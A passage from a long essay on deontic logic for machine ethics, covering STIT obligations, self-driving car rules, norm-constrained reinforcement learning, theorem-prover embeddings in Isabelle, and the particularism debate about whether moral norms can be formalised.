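The two accounts also disagree about the robot and the administrator. Suppose h1, h2 and h3 are each worth 10, because the data are gone, and h4 is worth 0. On the reduction, the robot has no duty to erase the data, since on h3, one of the best histories, it leaves them and the administrator deletes them. On Horty's account it does have that duty, because erasing the data is as good as leaving them if the administrator runs the clean-up and better if the administrator does not. So besides giving the gambler a duty it should not have, the reduction fails to give the robot this one.

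On Horty's account, however, a small change in the value of an outcome can remove a duty. If doing the job twice wastes a little effort, so that h1 is worth 9, leaving the data is better when the administrator runs the clean-up. Neither of the robot's actions then dominates the other, so its duty disappears, and the administrator's disappears for the same reason. Horty also defines obligations for groups, by treating the members' combined choices as those of a single agent. Together the two still ought to see to it that the data are gone, but neither is individually responsible, so a designer who wants the robot to act has to assign it the task.

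A group can also meet its duty while each member violates his own. In one of the Bochum exercises, Rick and Morty are going to a party, and their host will be satisfied if either brings wine or if one brings snacks and the other beer. Each ought to bring wine, since that satisfies the host whatever the other does. If they bring snacks and beer instead, they have met their duty as a group, but each has violated his individual duty.

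Under Horty's definition, a state consists of other agents' choices, not just any circumstances. This restriction matters because it rules out some bad arguments. Suppose a student reasons that he should slack because slacking is better than studying whether he passes (6 against 4) or fails (2 against 0). He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. If he has an 80% chance of passing after studying and a 10% chance after slacking, studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking 2.4. Passing is not another agent's independent choice, so Horty's definition does not support the student's argument.

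### Naming the action

STIT logic identifies an action by the histories it leaves open and gives it no name. Programmers do name actions, and in 1988 John-Jules Meyer based a deontic logic on dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed for reasoning about programs. Where a is an action, [a]A means that A is true after every possible execution of a. Meyer adds a sentence V, "there is a violation", which plays much the same role as Anderson's liability to sanction, and defines:

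- Fa as [a]V: every execution of a leads to a violation.
- Pa as ¬[a]V: some execution of a does not.
- Oa as F(not-a): every way of not doing a leads to a violation.

The operators now apply only to actions, so "it ought to be that the data are gone" is not a well-formed formula. Contrary-to-duty obligations are easy to express when they arise after the violation. If u is unlawful processing and e is erasure, then [u]Oe means that after processing the data unlawfully, the robot ought to erase them.

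Some old problems remain. A duty to post a letter still implies a duty to post or burn it, because doing neither is one way of not posting it. A risky action is also permitted as long as one of its possible executions avoids a violation, which is nearly as optimistic as the reduction's treatment of gambling.

Sequences of actions raise a further problem. Suppose the robot processes the data unlawfully and then erases them. If V stays true whatever the robot does next, every later action counts as forbidden, including the erasure. If the erasure makes V false, the sequence can end without a violation, so it is permitted as a whole although its first step is forbidden. Ron van der Meyden identified this problem and responded by classifying the individual steps, rather than the states they lead to, as permitted or not.

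### Obligations of a self-driving car

Researchers had already used a simplified version of Horty's logic with a theorem prover, including for a proof about hospital robots. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied the full semantics to a machine's controller. They began with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. They judged two of these too vague to formalise: to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident if one can do so without causing another. The other four became:

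| Rule | What the formula means |
|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind. | The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead. |
| Do not cut in recklessly. | The car ought to see to it that if it ever cuts in, it does not do so recklessly. |
| Right of way is given, not taken. | Each car ought to see to it that it does not proceed unless it has right of way, and all the cars together ought to see to it that somebody has it. |
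| Do not wait forever for a perfect gap. | A car that wants to change lanes is permitted not to insist on waiting until another car lets it in. |

The first rule can be formalised either as a duty to ensure that there is no collision or as a weaker duty not to deliberately bring one about. If a collision is unavoidable, the first duty no longer applies and the car trivially meets the second. Over a long stretch of road, no single action can rule out every collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore consider the second version more practical, with a faster low-level controller preventing the actual impact.

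In their first version of the right-of-way rule, each car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everybody else gives way. If a car skids on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, only the second alternative is left, so the car absurdly ought to make everybody else give way. They replaced this rule with "if the car does not have right of way, it does not proceed". I doubt this helps, because the new formula is logically equivalent to "either the car does not proceed or it has right of way", so a skidding car now ought to see to it that it has right of way.

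The result Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress most concerns accidents between other cars. Under the Mobileye proposal, a car is responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. But a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to brake and a third car to hit that second car. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. They therefore conclude that a rule allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident also allows the car to facilitate it.

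The driving rules do have a gap, but the formula fits the example badly. With α as the car and φ as the accident, [α dstit: φ] is true only if the accident happens on every history in the car's choice. Repeated braking makes a pile-up more likely but does not guarantee one, so by this definition the careless driver does not see to the accident. A logic without probabilities cannot represent what the driver did wrong.

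The second half of the study asks which obligations a given controller has. The model is an automaton, a diagram of states and actions in which every transition carries a weight. The value of a history might be the discounted sum of its weights or, say, the shortest time to collision that occurs on it. The model-checking algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each action available in the current state, compute the highest and lowest value of any history that begins with it.
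2. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
3. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker to determine whether A holds on every history that begins with it.
4. If A holds in all these cases, the agent ought to see to it that A.

This determines whether the controller has an obligation, which is different from whether it meets one. In the logic, a car can have an obligation and then act suboptimally.

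Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the method on a published controller for entering and leaving a motorway. As they expected, the obligation never to collide fails in every state except one in which the car has given up trying to enter. Another driver may do something reckless, so no action by the car guarantees safety. Even the obligation to avoid collisions given that none will occur fails for the same reason.

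A revised model lets the car yield or not yield while merging, and adds a second car that usually avoids collisions. With a high weight on yielding, the first car ought to see to it that it does not collide at the next step. With weights that make not yielding an optimal action, the car loses that obligation and gains permission to drive aggressively. Conversely, if the weights make considerate cruising the only optimal action, an ambulance using the controller may lose its permission to leave the motorway early.

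A robot's duties can also change as it acts. In Horty's logic, a robot that ought to erase data eventually, and has not yet done so, may lose that duty at the next moment even if it can still erase the data. After a suboptimal action, the robot is on a different branch, where the best remaining option may be something else. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the duty carries over if the robot has acted optimally and could not have erased the data yet.

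### Agents that learn

Many machines learn a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, in which an action leads to different states with known probabilities. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore replaces dominance with expected value, so that an action is optimal if no other has a higher expected value. It also defines strategic obligations as whatever the agent's best policy guarantees over the whole future. The idea comes from *Strategic Oughts*, a chapter of Horty's book, where he uses it to ask whether your duties now depend on what you will actually do later.

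In one example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, and each move has a 30% chance of sending it in a wrong direction. The shortest route passes over a playground, and the designers want at least a 0.75 probability that the drone avoids it. The most successful method adjusts the policy in small steps, each of which raises this probability if it is below 0.75 and raises the expected reward otherwise. This method reduced the reward from 142 to just under 120, whereas averaging the two adjustments at every step reduced it to below 110.

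Another experiment tested whether blocking forbidden actions during training teaches agents to avoid them. The agents moved around 24 random grids and had to stay away from coins that carried a reward. A filter prevented every violation, but agents that learned only from rewards did not learn to avoid the coins. Without the filter, their average probability of compliance would have been below 0.2.

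The method for checking obligations also scales fairly well. On a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, it took 20 to 25 seconds per formula using an old laptop processor.

However, the drone's best policy almost always takes it over the playground. The drone therefore has no strategic obligation, as defined, to avoid the playground. The designers imposed that obligation on the policy from outside.

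*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) distinguishes the reward that represents the agent's mission from an implicit reward that represents the norm. Having an obligation means that the best policy under this second reward would fulfil it. The paper's algorithm never computes the second reward. It starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and changes one action at a time, considering only changes that keep the probability of compliance high enough. It can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves. Random exploration helped on the harder of the two test models, but for one type of norm it found the best permitted policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

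### What an agent ought to do given what it knows

Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case in which the agent does not know which action is best. Ten miners are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. The shafts are about to flood. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which saves everybody in it but floods the other completely. If they block neither, the water divides and one miner drowns.

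| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But there is a simple argument that they ought to block one. The miners are in either shaft A or shaft B. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.

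Kolodny and MacFarlane accept both conditionals but reject the inference, so they give up modus ponens for conditionals of this kind. On their view, what one ought to do depends on the available information. The clause "if the miners are in A" adds to that information only for the purpose of evaluating the conditional, and the rescuers don't gain the information just because the miners are in A.

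Others distinguish two senses of "ought". The rescuers objectively ought to block the correct shaft, whichever it is, but given what they know, they subjectively ought to block neither. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) builds this distinction into STIT logic by grouping the situations that an agent cannot tell apart. In this logic, someone betting on a hidden coin knows that they objectively ought to win, but it is not the case that they subjectively ought to win.

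A robot directing the rescue needs the subjective "ought", which several of the logics considered so far do not provide. A ranking of worlds puts those in which the robot blocks the correct shaft at the top, and so implies that it ought to block one. Dominance reasoning over the two possible locations eliminates none of the three actions and so counts them all as optimal, because each way of blocking a shaft is best in one case.

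Expected value gives the right answer, and so does the worst-case rule that Engesser and Ciabattoni use for their driverless car. The two rules differ when the robot has better evidence. If it is 95% sure that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 9.5 miners on average and is better by expected value, but under the worst-case rule it should still block neither. The probabilities must be the agent's own. Those in the drone model describe the wind, whereas *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) uses probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs.

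### Who lists the choices and their values?

To derive an obligation in any of these STIT logics, someone must first specify what the agent can do and how good each outcome is. The 1993 paper *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* questions how useful a logic of "ought" is if applying it requires a full specification of beliefs, values and causal relations anyway. An engineer who has that specification can compute the best action directly.

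One reply, which works for the rewards that define a mission, is that nobody has to write the list by hand. The large model in the 2024 study came from recorded runs of a simulated cart balancing a pole, and the agents in the coin experiments began with arbitrary guesses about the rewards and corrected them as they explored. Learning rewards this way does not help with the drone, whose rewards were accurate but did not include the children on the playground.

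Another reply is to state the norm as a formula and leave its value function implicit, as Makarova and Abbas do. They acknowledge that assigning deontic values to histories requires a criterion for which histories are better, and that this criterion would itself have to be a logical statement of the norm. The values then seem unnecessary, although Horty's logic is supposed to derive obligations from them. Makarova and Abbas point to a STIT logic by van Berkel and Lyon that does not use utilities. Someone must still supply the norms, as with the list of rules in the previous section.

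The reply I find most convincing limits the logic to showing engineers what their numbers imply. The model checker showed that changing a few weights replaces a duty not to collide with a permission to drive aggressively, which would be hard to guess from a table of weights. But it cannot detect that an action is missing from the model. If the model of a care robot contains no action for asking a nurse, the robot can never have an obligation to ask one, and every check on that model will give the same result whether or not a nurse is in the room.

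## Choosing the logic to fit the task and testing it by theorem prover

SDL produces a contradiction from the care robot's norms, ranking logics do not turn the duty to erase the data into an unconditional instruction, and defeasible rules resolve some conflicts only if somebody enters a priority. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to stay open for quite some time. They propose building tools that let a designer swap one logic for another, rerun the same example and compare the results.

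Their LogiKEy framework has three layers:

- **Logics.** The lowest layer contains deontic logics such as SDL, Åqvist's system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic, and combinations of these with logics of time or knowledge.
- **Theories.** The middle layer contains sets of norms, such as a data-protection regulation or a moral philosopher's theory, written in one of those logics.
- **Applications.** The top layer puts a theory to work, for example in the ethical governor of a smart home.

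Each layer depends on the one below it, but a problem at a higher layer can lead the designer to revise a lower one. If a regulation turns out to be contradictory, for instance, the designer can consider whether the norms or the logic are at fault and change either, whereas most other systems fix the logic in advance.

### How an embedding works

LogiKEy defines the truth conditions of each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, a technique called semantical embedding. Good theorem provers already exist for higher-order logic, so this avoids the years of work it would take to write a new prover for every deontic logic. Alonzo Church's version of higher-order logic is a logic of functions. It allows general statements about properties and functions as well as individuals, and it assigns every expression a type, which prevents paradoxes.

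A sentence of deontic logic is true at some worlds and false at others, so the embedding treats it as a function from worlds to truth values. L, for example, becomes the function that yields "true" for exactly those worlds where the robot processes the data lawfully. The notation λw. followed by a condition stands for the function that yields "true" for a world w if w meets the condition. The connectives then have simple definitions:

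- ¬φ is λw. ¬(φ(w)).
- φ & ψ is λw. (φ(w) & ψ(w)).

Now write wRv for "v is ideal relative to w". The definition of obligation in SDL is:

Oφ = λw. ∀v (wRv → φ(v))

The obligation operator O takes a function φ from worlds to truth values and returns another function, Oφ, which is true at w if φ is true at every world that is ideal relative to w. This is SDL's truth condition for obligation. The only axiom the designer has to add is seriality, ∀w ∃v wRv. A formula φ is valid if ∀w φ(w).

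The axioms of SDL are now theorems that a machine can prove, with D following from seriality.

Changing the logic means changing the definitions. For system E, the designer replaces R with the relation "at least as good as" and defines conditional obligation as follows:

O(ψ/φ) = λx. ∀w ((φ(w) & ∀y (φ(y) → w ≥ y)) → ψ(w))

The part before the last arrow picks out the optimal φ-worlds, and the formula requires ψ to be true at all of them. The complete embedding of system E takes about 30 lines of code.

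Benzmüller and colleagues mostly work in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs step by step and can call on automatic provers to fill in steps. Its model finder, Nitpick, can refute a conjecture by finding a situation in which it is false. In a test on system E, Isabelle proved that if the ranking of worlds is transitive, then the rule that distinguishes Åqvist's system G holds, which allows a condition to be strengthened with anything permitted under it. Nitpick showed that the converse is false by producing a ranking that obeys the rule but is not transitive.

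An embedding is only useful if it is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues require a proof of faithfulness for every logic they add, and they have one for system E. They also recommend testing the code on known problems, because a proof on paper cannot rule out a programming error.

### The running example in Isabelle

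Benzmüller and colleagues gave Isabelle a version of the care robot's problem that applies general rules, such as "data belonging to Europeans are protected by the regulation", to one data item belonging to a European called Peter.

With the embedding of SDL, Nitpick found no model of the norms and facts. This suggests that they are inconsistent but does not prove it, because Nitpick searches only finite models. An automatic prover then derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds, the same one as in Chisholm's paradox. The norms and facts make E both true and false at every world that is ideal relative to the actual one, and seriality guarantees at least one such world.

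Isabelle also lists the premises a proof uses. Here they include axiom D as well as the norms, so the designer can see that the logic contributes to the problem.

With the embedding of system E, Nitpick found a model of the norms, which shows that they are consistent. It also found a countermodel to the absurd conclusion that somebody ought to kill Mary. The automatic provers found no contradiction before they ran out of time, but that alone would not have proved the norms consistent.

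Benzmüller and colleagues call this analysis successful. It succeeds as a test of consistency, but it does not show that the robot gets the right instruction. As in the earlier ranking of the robot's four worlds, the unconditional duty is to keep the data, and the duty to erase them holds only on the condition that the robot has processed them unlawfully. The queries about consistency and about Mary do not reveal this, so a useful test suite must also include the questions the robot will ask.

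### Gewirth's argument for rights

Provers can examine moral philosophy in the same way as regulations. Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being, and that any such agent must accept this or contradict themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
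3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. This holds for whoever "I" refers to, so every agent has the right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle. They used Carmo and Jones's logic and added quantifiers and David Kaplan's logic of context-dependent words such as "I". To make the argument valid, they had to supply three premises that Gewirth had left implicit or stated differently:

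- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good from an agent's perspective.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This replaces the more familiar principle that "ought" implies "can", and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think that it is closer to Gewirth's own text.

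A standard laptop checks the completed proof in under a second. Nitpick confirmed that the premises are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two worlds. This rules out a proof that works only because the premises contradict each other. But the theory is about what people owe to others, and a model with one individual does not show that the premises can all be true when there are several agents.

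The proof also depends on what "valid" means. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use Kaplan's definition, under which a sentence is valid if it is true in every context of utterance, at the world of that context. The standard example is "I am here now", which is true whenever somebody says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere. Kaplan's validity is weaker than truth at every world in every context.

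The first added premise supplies much of the argument's moral content. It leads from what is good for me to what ought to be the case, and the "ought" in the formula is not relative to me. An egoist who thinks that my needs give reasons only to me will reject it. The second premise is questionable because, read literally, it implies that whenever an illness makes somebody's well-being impossible, some individual is interfering with it. Isabelle cannot establish whether either premise is true, but the formal proof shows critics exactly which assumptions they can dispute. It matters which premises a machine would have to accept because András Kornai has proposed Gewirth's principle as a constraint on artificial general intelligence.

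### Parfit's population paradox

Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. One route to it, the mere addition paradox, compares three populations. A consists of very happy people. A+ contains the same people and some others whose lives are less good but still worth living. B is as large as A+, and everyone in it has the same welfare, slightly above the average in A+.

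Three judgments are tempting: A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds lives worth living; B is better than A+; and A is better than B. These judgments contradict each other if "at least as good as" is transitive and all three populations are comparable, because B must then be better than A. Anyone who drops the third judgment can repeat the step until the repugnant conclusion follows.

Some philosophers avoid the paradox by denying that "better than" is transitive, which many others find too radical. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded the paradox in Isabelle using preference-based logics of the kind Åqvist studied, and tested conditions weaker than transitivity on the ranking of worlds. Acyclicity, which requires only that no chain of strict improvements leads back to its starting point, is enough to avoid the contradiction.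 A can then be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A.

Weakening transitivity to the interval order condition does not remove the contradiction. This condition allows equal goodness to be non-transitive, as when two differences are each too small to notice but their sum is not. Parent and Benzmüller count quasi-transitivity, which requires only strict betterness to be transitive, among the solutions. But if "best" means maximal, quasi-transitivity leads to an inconsistency when the number of worlds is finite. With infinitely many worlds, even full transitivity is compatible with the three judgments on that reading of "best".

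This last finding is the most surprising, because the paradox doesn't seem to concern the number of possible worlds. It also shows that, under maximality, some formulas are satisfiable in transitive models only if the model is infinite, so a designer cannot rely on searching finite models to show that such a set of norms is consistent. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to moral philosophers to decide whether the formalisation makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive.

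### A logic of maxims

Immanuel Kant's Formula of the Universal Law requires us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this for that purpose". In 2022 Singh formalised the formula with Carmo and Jones's logic and tested the formalisation in Isabelle. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) goes further by building a logic whose deontic operators apply to maxims instead of actions or states of affairs. In this logic, a maxim is permissible only if the agent can will both it and its universal version without contradiction.

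In one example, Karli wants to get travel money from Jan by promising repayment that she does not intend to make. The logic derives a prohibition in four steps:

1. Replace the names with variables. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. Somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money, so in willing the law, Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
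3. People believe promises of repayment only if nobody makes false ones. So in that world promising does not cause anyone to get travel money.
4. In willing her maxim, Karli wills that her promise does cause her to get the money. This contradicts 3.

An advantage of including the purpose is that the rules don't need an exception to "do not harm" for surgery. Cutting Jan to take a job from her fails the test, but a surgeon who cuts her, with her consent, to save her life passes it, even if the knife moves in the same way.

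The third step relies on a very strong premise. If we add that someone has made one false promise to repay, it follows that nobody believes such promises in the actual world either. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most". Olson wrote the proofs by hand, and a theorem prover could expose this sort of consequence early.

Olson also assumes that somebody has already formulated the maxim properly. If someone enters Karli's plan to murder Jan as a plan to "destroy a collection of cells", the system may classify it as permissible. Choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment, so with this logic engineers have to encode less moral intuition but still need some.

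### Reasoners for narrower questions

Other systems start from a fixed logic or method and answer a more specific question.

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello asked whether a code of conduct guarantees a good outcome if robots obey it. They used a proof system called Athena to encode Horty's logic of what agents ought to do. In their hospital example, one robot looks after a patient on life support and another looks after a patient who needs an extremely expensive painkiller. Athena can prove that the best outcome follows from a code that forbids the first robot from ending life support and the second from delaying the painkiller. The designers specify which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes, and the proof does not establish which outcome is best.

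Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated the doctrine of double effect in 2017. Their system determines whether an action with good and bad effects is permissible. Roughly, the action must not be forbidden in itself, the good must sufficiently outweigh the bad, and the agent must intend only the good and must not use the bad as a means to it. Diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save several can meet these conditions, but pushing somebody in front of the trolley cannot, because harming that person is the means of stopping it.

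The choice of logic matters because the doctrine distinguishes what an agent intends from what the agent merely foresees. In Olson's logic, willing something entails willing whatever follows from it, including its effects. A doctor who wills a treatment that causes nausea therefore wills the nausea, so the logic cannot express the distinction.

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, checks whether an action is permissible under a principle that the user selects, such as utilitarianism or double effect. The user describes the possible actions, their causes and effects, and the agent's intentions, and the software tests this model against the principle. HERA lets designers compare moral principles on the same case, and LogiKEy lets them compare logics as well. Lindner and Bentzen later formalised Kant's second formula, which concerns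 treating people as ends. Olson objects that their version rests on an informal and subjective notion of what it means to affect somebody.

Provers for defeasible rules determine which conclusions hold when rules conflict. They are fast because, for rules without quantifiers, the running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. Benzmüller and colleagues note that the prover from Governatori's group does not let users switch easily between systems of normative reasoning.

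### Varying the logic in an experiment

An experiment should be able to show whether the best logic depends on the task. Farjami and colleagues used LogiKEy to compare four logics on 103 short problems in natural language. Of these, 47 concern bioethics, 24 modal notions such as obligation and necessity, 17 default reasoning, 10 common sense and 5 classical logic. Each problem consists of premises, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. In one, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the hypothesis is that you ought to give it.

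A language model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V1, translated each problem into first-order logic, which has no deontic operators, or into one of three deontic logics (SDL, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic). Isabelle then tried to prove the hypothesis. The system also checked that the premises were consistent, so that no logic could succeed by deriving everything from a contradiction. If the proof failed, the language model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times.

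| | First-order logic | SDL (KD) | System E | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, GPT-4o | 39.81% | 77.67% | 51.46% | 74.76% |
| All problems, DeepSeek | 42.72% | 76.70% | 60.19% | 61.17% |
| Bioethics only, GPT-4o | 12.77% | 76.60% | 38.30% | 82.98% |
| Bioethics only, DeepSeek | 14.89% | 68.09% | 53.19% | 65.96% |
| Syntax errors, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 5.8% |
| Syntax errors, DeepSeek | 3.9% | 7.8% | 16.5% | 19.4% |

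The clearest result is the failure of first-order logic on bioethics, which supports the case for built-in deontic operators. On common-sense problems, however, first-order logic did best with both language models, at 80% and 90%. The differences between SDL and Carmo and Jones's logic are much less certain. With GPT-4o, SDL leads by three problems out of 103 overall and trails by three out of 47 in bioethics.

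SDL did well despite failing on the robot's norms, partly because simple formulas are easier for a language model to write, as the syntax errors suggest. Some of the problems also treat factual detachment as correct. System E does not allow that inference, which its defenders consider a strength of the system, but it probably lost some points as a result.

The success rate is also a generous measure, because the language model can add premises when it revises an explanation. In the case of the feverish patient, its first revision in SDL added that if the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut, you ought to give the treatment. This comes close to assuming the hypothesis. Choosing a logic for a machine that acts on its conclusions also requires knowing how often the machine would accept a conclusion that does not follow. The experiment does not show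 this for any of the logics, because every problem has a hypothesis that the system is supposed to prove.

Both language models were about two years old when the study appeared in 2026. Newer models would presumably make fewer syntax errors, which could help the richer deontic logics most. The ranking in the table may therefore depend as much on those two models as on the logics.

### The price of expressive power

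Higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is valid. Researchers who work with efficient special-purpose logics see this as a reason not to build a robot's reasoner on higher-order logic.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply that the embedding does not make an easy problem hard. A question in a decidable logic such as SDL becomes a question in a decidable part of higher-order logic, and Isabelle passes it to solvers specialised for such parts. The millisecond proof in the data-protection example and the fast check of Gewirth's argument support this.

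They also report that when a student embedded a version of STIT logic with time, the model finders failed to respond, because the logic requires infinite models and the tools search only finite ones. During development, the designer can try a different encoding. But a robot has to act within a fixed time, so its designer must decide in advance what it does when the prover returns neither a proof nor a countermodel. For a critical action, the sensible default is to hold back and ask a person, though some emergencies leave no time for that.

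### Does choosing the logic choose the answer?

A more philosophical worry is that a designer can choose the verdict by choosing the logic. Once the care robot has processed the data unlawfully, for example, system E yields an unconditional duty to keep them, Carmo and Jones's logic yields an actual duty to erase them, and SDL yields both duties and every other formula. A company that wanted to keep the data could choose system E and present the result as a proof.

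LogiKEy's method makes the danger worse in one respect. Designers who follow it explore what a theory implies and revise the theory or the logic if the results do not match their expectations. This is reasonable if the expectations are well-founded judgments about clear cases, but the method does not prevent designers from expecting whatever is convenient.

The best reply is that using a fixed logic hides the choice without removing it. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, give an example from mathematics. Some proof libraries stipulate that 1/0 = 0 because this simplifies automatic proofs. It then follows as a theorem that some number equals 1/0, and later users may mistake this for a mathematical fact. Benzmüller and his colleagues accept such conventions but want them to stay visible and open to revision. Similarly, an engineer who uses SDL because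 it came with the software has made a decision about contrary-to-duty obligations without noticing it.

An alternative to choosing a logic for each task is to find a single logic rich enough for all of them. Edward Zalta's system for metaphysics and mathematics is a serious attempt at such a foundation. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto object that its richness comes from many distinctive assumptions, and that researchers who reject some of them cannot use it. LogiKEy also uses a single logic, higher-order logic, at its lowest level, but only to describe the others, so researchers can embed system E without accepting it.

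They concede that the case for using many logics is stronger in philosophy than in much industrial verification, where one well-understood foundation may be the better choice. Ethical governors fall in between, because their norms are as contested as philosophical questions but their users need a stable product.

A designer can still choose a logic because it gives the verdict they want, even when that choice is visible. To make this less likely, the designer can settle the test cases, with the expected answers and the reasons for them, before choosing a logic, then run the final theory in several logics and publish all the verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the choice among those logics did not determine the answer. When they differ, as they do about the robot's data, somebody with authority over the norms should decide, and an auditor should be able to see that they did.

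## The case that moral norms cannot be put into formulas

Choosing a logic is worthwhile only if someone can write down the norms it will work on. Some philosophers argue that nobody can write down moral norms in this way, or that doing so would not make a machine fit to decide. The main dispute is between particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles, and generalists, who think it does. Two further arguments, about the meaning of words and about motives, do not depend on which side is right.

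### McDowell: no code captures what a good person knows

John McDowell published this argument in 1979:

1. If moral competence consisted in knowing a set of rules, applying those rules mechanically would give verdicts that a competent person accepts.
2. Whatever rules somebody writes, cases will come up in which applying them mechanically strikes a competent person as wrong.
3. The person need not have changed their mind. The rules may simply have failed to express what the person already understood.
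4. So moral competence does not consist in knowing a set of rules.

Suppose the data the care robot processed unlawfully include the last recording of a patient's voice. The patient has died, and her daughter asks for the recording. Sentence (3) requires erasure, and the exception for legal claims does not apply. A drafter can add an exception for bereaved relatives, but on McDowell's view there will always be another case that needs an exception. He thinks a good person knows what to do by seeing the situation in a certain way, not by working it out from principles.

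The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's reply that perceiving the answer to a moral question is compatible with rules determining it. Similarly, a speaker can simply hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar is a system of rules.

McDowell also relies on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might continue the series after 1000 with 1004 and 1008, and insist that he is going on in the same way. A second rule for applying the first would not help, because he could misunderstand that one too. But the argument applies equally to arithmetic, and computers add 2 very reliably. The example therefore does not show that a machine cannot follow moral rules, even if it shows something about human understanding.

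The argument's scope depends on what counts as a code. If any finite procedure counts, premise 2 also applies to neural networks, and no computer could match a good person's judgement. McDowell's argument gives little support to a claim that strong. If only rules that people can write down count, a trained network might acquire that judgement without them. But Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, expect explicit rules to fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and systems that learn from examples to fail when an exception differs greatly from anything in their training data. Either kind of system could mishandle the daughter's request.

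### Dancy: reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's argument concerns morality itself and not only what people know about it:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against an act in another, or not count at all.
2. A general moral principle gives a feature the same significance in every case.
3. So there are no true general moral principles.

Philosophers call premise 1 holism about reasons. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. In one of Dancy's examples, a boy squashes worms for fun, and his pleasure counts against doing it. If Dancy is right, even Ross's prima facie duties are too rigid, since Ross allowed other duties to outweigh a duty of gratitude but assumed that gratitude always counts in favour of an act.

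PhilPapers' *Moral particularism* quotes a more cautious formulation from Dancy, that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weaker form of holism, on which some features count differently in different cases while others always count on the same side. It is hard to think of a case, for instance, in which an animal's suffering does not count against the act that causes it. If such constant features exist, line 3 does not follow, and a programmer can write principles about them.

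### Horty's reply, with an example

In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2007) applies default logic to Dancy's argument. His account undermines premise 2 because a default is a general principle, yet whether its condition is a reason in a particular case depends on which other defaults apply. Some defaults give reasons to disregard others, as the one about the risk of infection does in the nephew example.

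Let Q stand for "the patient asks the robot to erase the data" and T for "somebody has threatened the patient to make them ask". Consider three defaults:

- d1: Q ⇒ E. A request is a reason to erase the data.
- d2: T ⇒ disregard d1.
- d3: Q & T ⇒ ¬E. A request made under threat is a reason to keep the data, because somebody may be trying to destroy evidence.

| Facts | Defaults that count | Result | Is the request a reason to erase? |
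|---|---|---|---|
| Q | d1 | The robot ought to erase the data. | yes |
| Q and T | d2 and d3 | The robot ought to keep the data. | no |

In the second case the facts also trigger d1, but d2 removes it from consideration. The significance of the request changes under the same list of defaults, so holism is compatible with general principles.

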